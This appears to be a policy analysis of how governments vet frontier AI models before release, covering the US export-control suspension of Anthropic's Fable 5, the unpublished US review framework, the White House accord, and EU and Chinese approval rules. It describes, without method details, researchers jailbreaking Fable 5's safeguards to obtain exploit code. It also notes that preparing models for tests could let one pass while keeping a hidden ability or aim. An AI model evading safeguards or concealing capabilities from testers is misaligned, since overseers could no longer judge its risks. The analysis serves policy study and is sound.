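Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. A developer can therefore decline the review, or release its model after a bad result, without breaking the order. If officials treat a developer unfairly, it can't rely on the order in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps: major developers may not take part, the definition of a covered model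 may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The benchmarks also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify for review.

Lawyers doubted from the start that the scheme would be voluntary in practice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests it may come close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The order's denial of a licensing requirement limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

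### How export controls took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few vetted partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

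Reports of how long Fable 5 was offline differ, mostly because people measure different periods. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the relevant dates. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, so the interruption in service lasted 19 days. The government cleared Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June, 14 days after the order.

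The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company by notifying it directly. A Harvard Law Review essay traces this power to Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations and calls the letter secret. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays Bloomberg's account of the threat of criminal charges. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented.

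It is unclear whether the power covers models that run on a company's own servers. When a user abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, the weights stay where they are, and the Harvard essay raises the question of whether the company has exported anything. If courts decided that it hadn't, the department might still be able to control weight transfers, but it would lose the power it used against Fable 5.

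A company can appeal an export-control decision to a senior Commerce Department official. The governing statute exempts these decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of US agencies, but a company could still argue in court that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked what criteria the department used, who would decide whether access could resume, and whether the department would make general rules after public comment (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

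The evidence for the order was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Most of what the public knows about this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it reported that every model it tried, including eight that it named, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

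If Anthropic is right about the other models, the case for withdrawal is much weaker, because an overseer should count only the harm that withdrawal would prevent. Suppose an unacceptable Fable 5 would lead to harm of 50 B, where B is the benefit of an acceptable one, but attackers could do 45 B of that harm with other public models. Withdrawal would then prevent only 5 B of harm. Under the rule in the previous section, the government should withdraw the model if the probability that it is acceptable is below 83%, rather than 98%. If losing the model would also do 2 B of harm to its users, the threshold falls to 50%.

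The government could reply that the Amazon report was evidence about the safeguards, whatever the model produced. A method that gets a harmless answer past a safeguard may also get a dangerous one past it, and Fable 5's underlying model could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Anthropic answers that its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon method got only such requests past them. Outsiders would need to see attempts to use the method for more dangerous tasks to judge who is right.

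Unnamed officials gave a different reason for the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which one official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. If so, the model's safeguards may have mattered less than the time the government needed to prepare for it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but cautions that this claim also rests on anonymous sources.

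The government first relaxed the order for Mythos 5. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that this covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls four days later and confirmed this publicly (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, he tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks. The Next Web reports that the company also agreed to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity.

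Most of these conditions concern Anthropic's future cooperation. Anthropic's technical change was a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Other developers could not tell from the order or its removal how strong their own safeguards would have to be.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 only a limited release on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially cleared (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week rollout restricted to approved organisations. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely view that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Nobody has published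 the evidence for restricting GPT-5.6. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's model offline.

The agencies finished the review framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but did not describe the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, testers in allied countries could lose the chance to find dangers that the NSA's hacking benchmarks don't cover.

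De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some test details should remain classified. But she objects that nobody outside the process knows which models it covers, how long a review can last, who gets early access and why, how a developer can challenge a decision, or what the public will learn. Export rules for encryption and computer hardware offer a precedent. For decades the government published the technical limits that triggered those rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. An AI overseer can likewise publish its rule and hide only the test questions.

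Her proposed remedy would make the review resemble a legal approval process. Each review would end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. If time ran out before a decision, the developer could go ahead unless the government invoked a legal power to stop it.

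The last rule is the riskiest. In the worked example, an untested model is only 80% likely to be acceptable, far below the required 98%, so a late review should not end in release. De Mooy's exception would cover this case if the government had a suitable power to invoke. At present it would have to rely on export controls or something equally improvised, so her deadline would be safer if Congress first created a proper blocking power.

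### Audits without a veto

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls over its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and an independent board committee oversees the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it morally binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as acknowledging that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

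The administration has since added some pressure and a timetable. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Trump's new AI task force told the companies in October to report incidents. On 3 December, according to CNA (2026), the task force and the companies agreed on these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls.
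- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

A company that meets all these dates may still have no audit results. Even the lightest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme takes weeks to a few months, so an auditor hired on 31 December may have little to tell the board in January. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. An auditor that finds the controls don't work can tell the board but can't stop the model.

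State laws can make such duties binding without adding a veto. Illinois requires audits but gives nobody the power to block a model because of the findings. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These laws would help a future overseer by creating records and a supply of experienced auditors. A developer that ignored a bad finding would also risk lawsuits and public criticism, but a $1 million penalty is small compared with a release worth $1 billion.

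### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to remove general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, from the market. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

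After notification, the Commission can act in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may include source code.
3. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk.
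4. Where necessary and appropriate, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before requiring measures, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. That might not deter a developer whose release was worth €10 billion, although defying the Commission would have other consequences in a market as large as the EU. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

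The Commission has to build a case before it can block a model, whereas the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in an evening with a letter. The European procedure protects developers far better against arbitrary decisions, but it may be too slow for a model that is already causing harm. It also works poorly for open-weight models, because their weights can't be recalled after release. For those models, the Commission's powers would be most useful if it used the early notification to start asking questions during training.

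### China's test before public release

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it launches. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handle applications first, and the national body makes the final decision. The rules provide no special appeal, so developers can use only China's general procedures for challenging official decisions.

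A technical document from 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, sets unusually precise quotas for the developer's own assessment.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
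| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The developer draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must update at least monthly. The 31 listed risks include content that undermines state power or socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. Regulators then test the model themselves.

The requirement in the last row of the table is a good idea for any overseer because it fails a model that refuses everything. Such a model would pass a test that only counted harmful answers. The quotas would still be useless against catastrophic risks, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass. That might be tolerable for misleading advertisements but not for instructions to make a weapon. The test also mainly measures what a model will tell the public, and hardly measures what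 it could do for a skilled attacker.

Companies have adapted to the process. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that an unnamed employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said its model had failed at first for reasons that weren't very clear. He said the company asked its peers, guessed, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after months. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that specialised agencies now help companies prepare their models for the test. This preparation may really remove the content that regulators object to, since a model that reliably refuses a political question complies with the rule. If regulators were testing for a hidden ability or aim, similar preparation could help a model pass without removing that ability or aim.

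The regulator's public lists included 346 approved services by the end of March 2025. The lists leave out companies that failed or never applied, so outsiders can't use them to work out how often the regulator rejects a good model or approves a bad one.

### For and against a legal veto

Anthropic supported giving the government power to block models before such a power was used against it, and it repeated that support on the day it lost Fable 5. It wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, with the same rules for all developers of leading models. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly every new release in the industry would stop. That seems right, because no developer claims perfect safeguards, but the Commerce Department never announced such a standard. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since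 it already employs the specialists that a detailed approval process would require.

The company's position is consistent even if it refused a request to wait, as the unnamed official claimed, because a company can support a legal veto and still reject an informal one. But if developers can reject informal vetoes, the public has to rely on their judgement until a law exists, which is a reason for Congress to act sooner.

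The Trump administration officially opposes mandatory licensing. The June order credits US leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation. The government could set up a voluntary system in 60 days without waiting for Congress, revise its benchmarks as models change, and avoid writing a standard of proof into law while tests remain poor. But the system is much less voluntary if the government can take a company's best-selling model offline after a disagreement.

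Transformer's critic accepts that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears, but he calls the Fable order arbitrary and objects that it came after customers had begun to rely on the model. He also thinks the motive can't be judged, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the government could use its role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration. Nothing on record proves that this happened to Fable 5. A published standard would have let outsiders check and, if the government's reasons were sound, would have protected it from the suspicion.

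Congress may now reconsider. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand incident reporting, require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. None of these changes would let the government block a model, but Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

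### Free speech

A US law requiring approval before an AI model's release would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts presume that a prior restraint, which stops people from publishing until an official agrees, is unconstitutional. A developer could argue that a model's weights are information and that its answers are speech that users have a right to receive.

Encryption is the closest precedent. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any new decision, so the question was never settled.

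Defenders of a veto can reply that the government may regulate what software does, even if writing it is a form of expression. An overseer that tests whether a model can break into a power station isn't judging anyone's opinions. This argument is strong for a paid service that carries out tasks on other people's computers, but weaker for a researcher who publishes weights with a paper about them. Yet a mistaken approval would do the most harm when the weights are published.

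If courts treated approval as a prior restraint, they might still allow it under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. The burden of proof would be the hardest condition for an AI overseer to meet. Approval regulation requires the developer to show that its model is safe, but under *Freedman* the government would have to show that the model is dangerous. With today's tests, neither side could prove its case for many models, so the outcome would often depend on which side the court required to prove it.

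China's filing test shows why the free speech objection matters even where the First Amendment doesn't apply. If the law allows it, a body with the power to refuse models that help with weapons can also refuse models for their political answers. Legislators could reduce this risk by listing the harms that justify a refusal, stating that a model's viewpoints are not grounds for one, and giving developers a quick appeal to a court.

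### The advantage to large firms

Approval costs a small developer proportionally more, since a $1 million audit would take 10% of the value of a $10 million release. Large companies can also afford to hire former officials and lawyers who know what the reviewers want. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy adds to this advantage. The big companies have read the US framework, but the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

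Companies that use AI face a similar problem. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access to restricted models and finds no published criteria for joining them. An approved bank can use such a model to find and fix its software flaws weeks before a smaller competitor gets access. If attackers get a comparable model in the meantime, the smaller bank will be easier to attack.

A law that exempted developers with low revenue would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. It makes more sense to exempt models that are clearly too weak to pose a severe risk, and to pay for small developers' audits from a common fund. Publishing the rules would cost almost nothing and would remove the advantage of inside knowledge. Open-source developers would still face a stricter standard than companies that keep their weights private, but that disadvantage reflects the greater risk of releasing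 weights.
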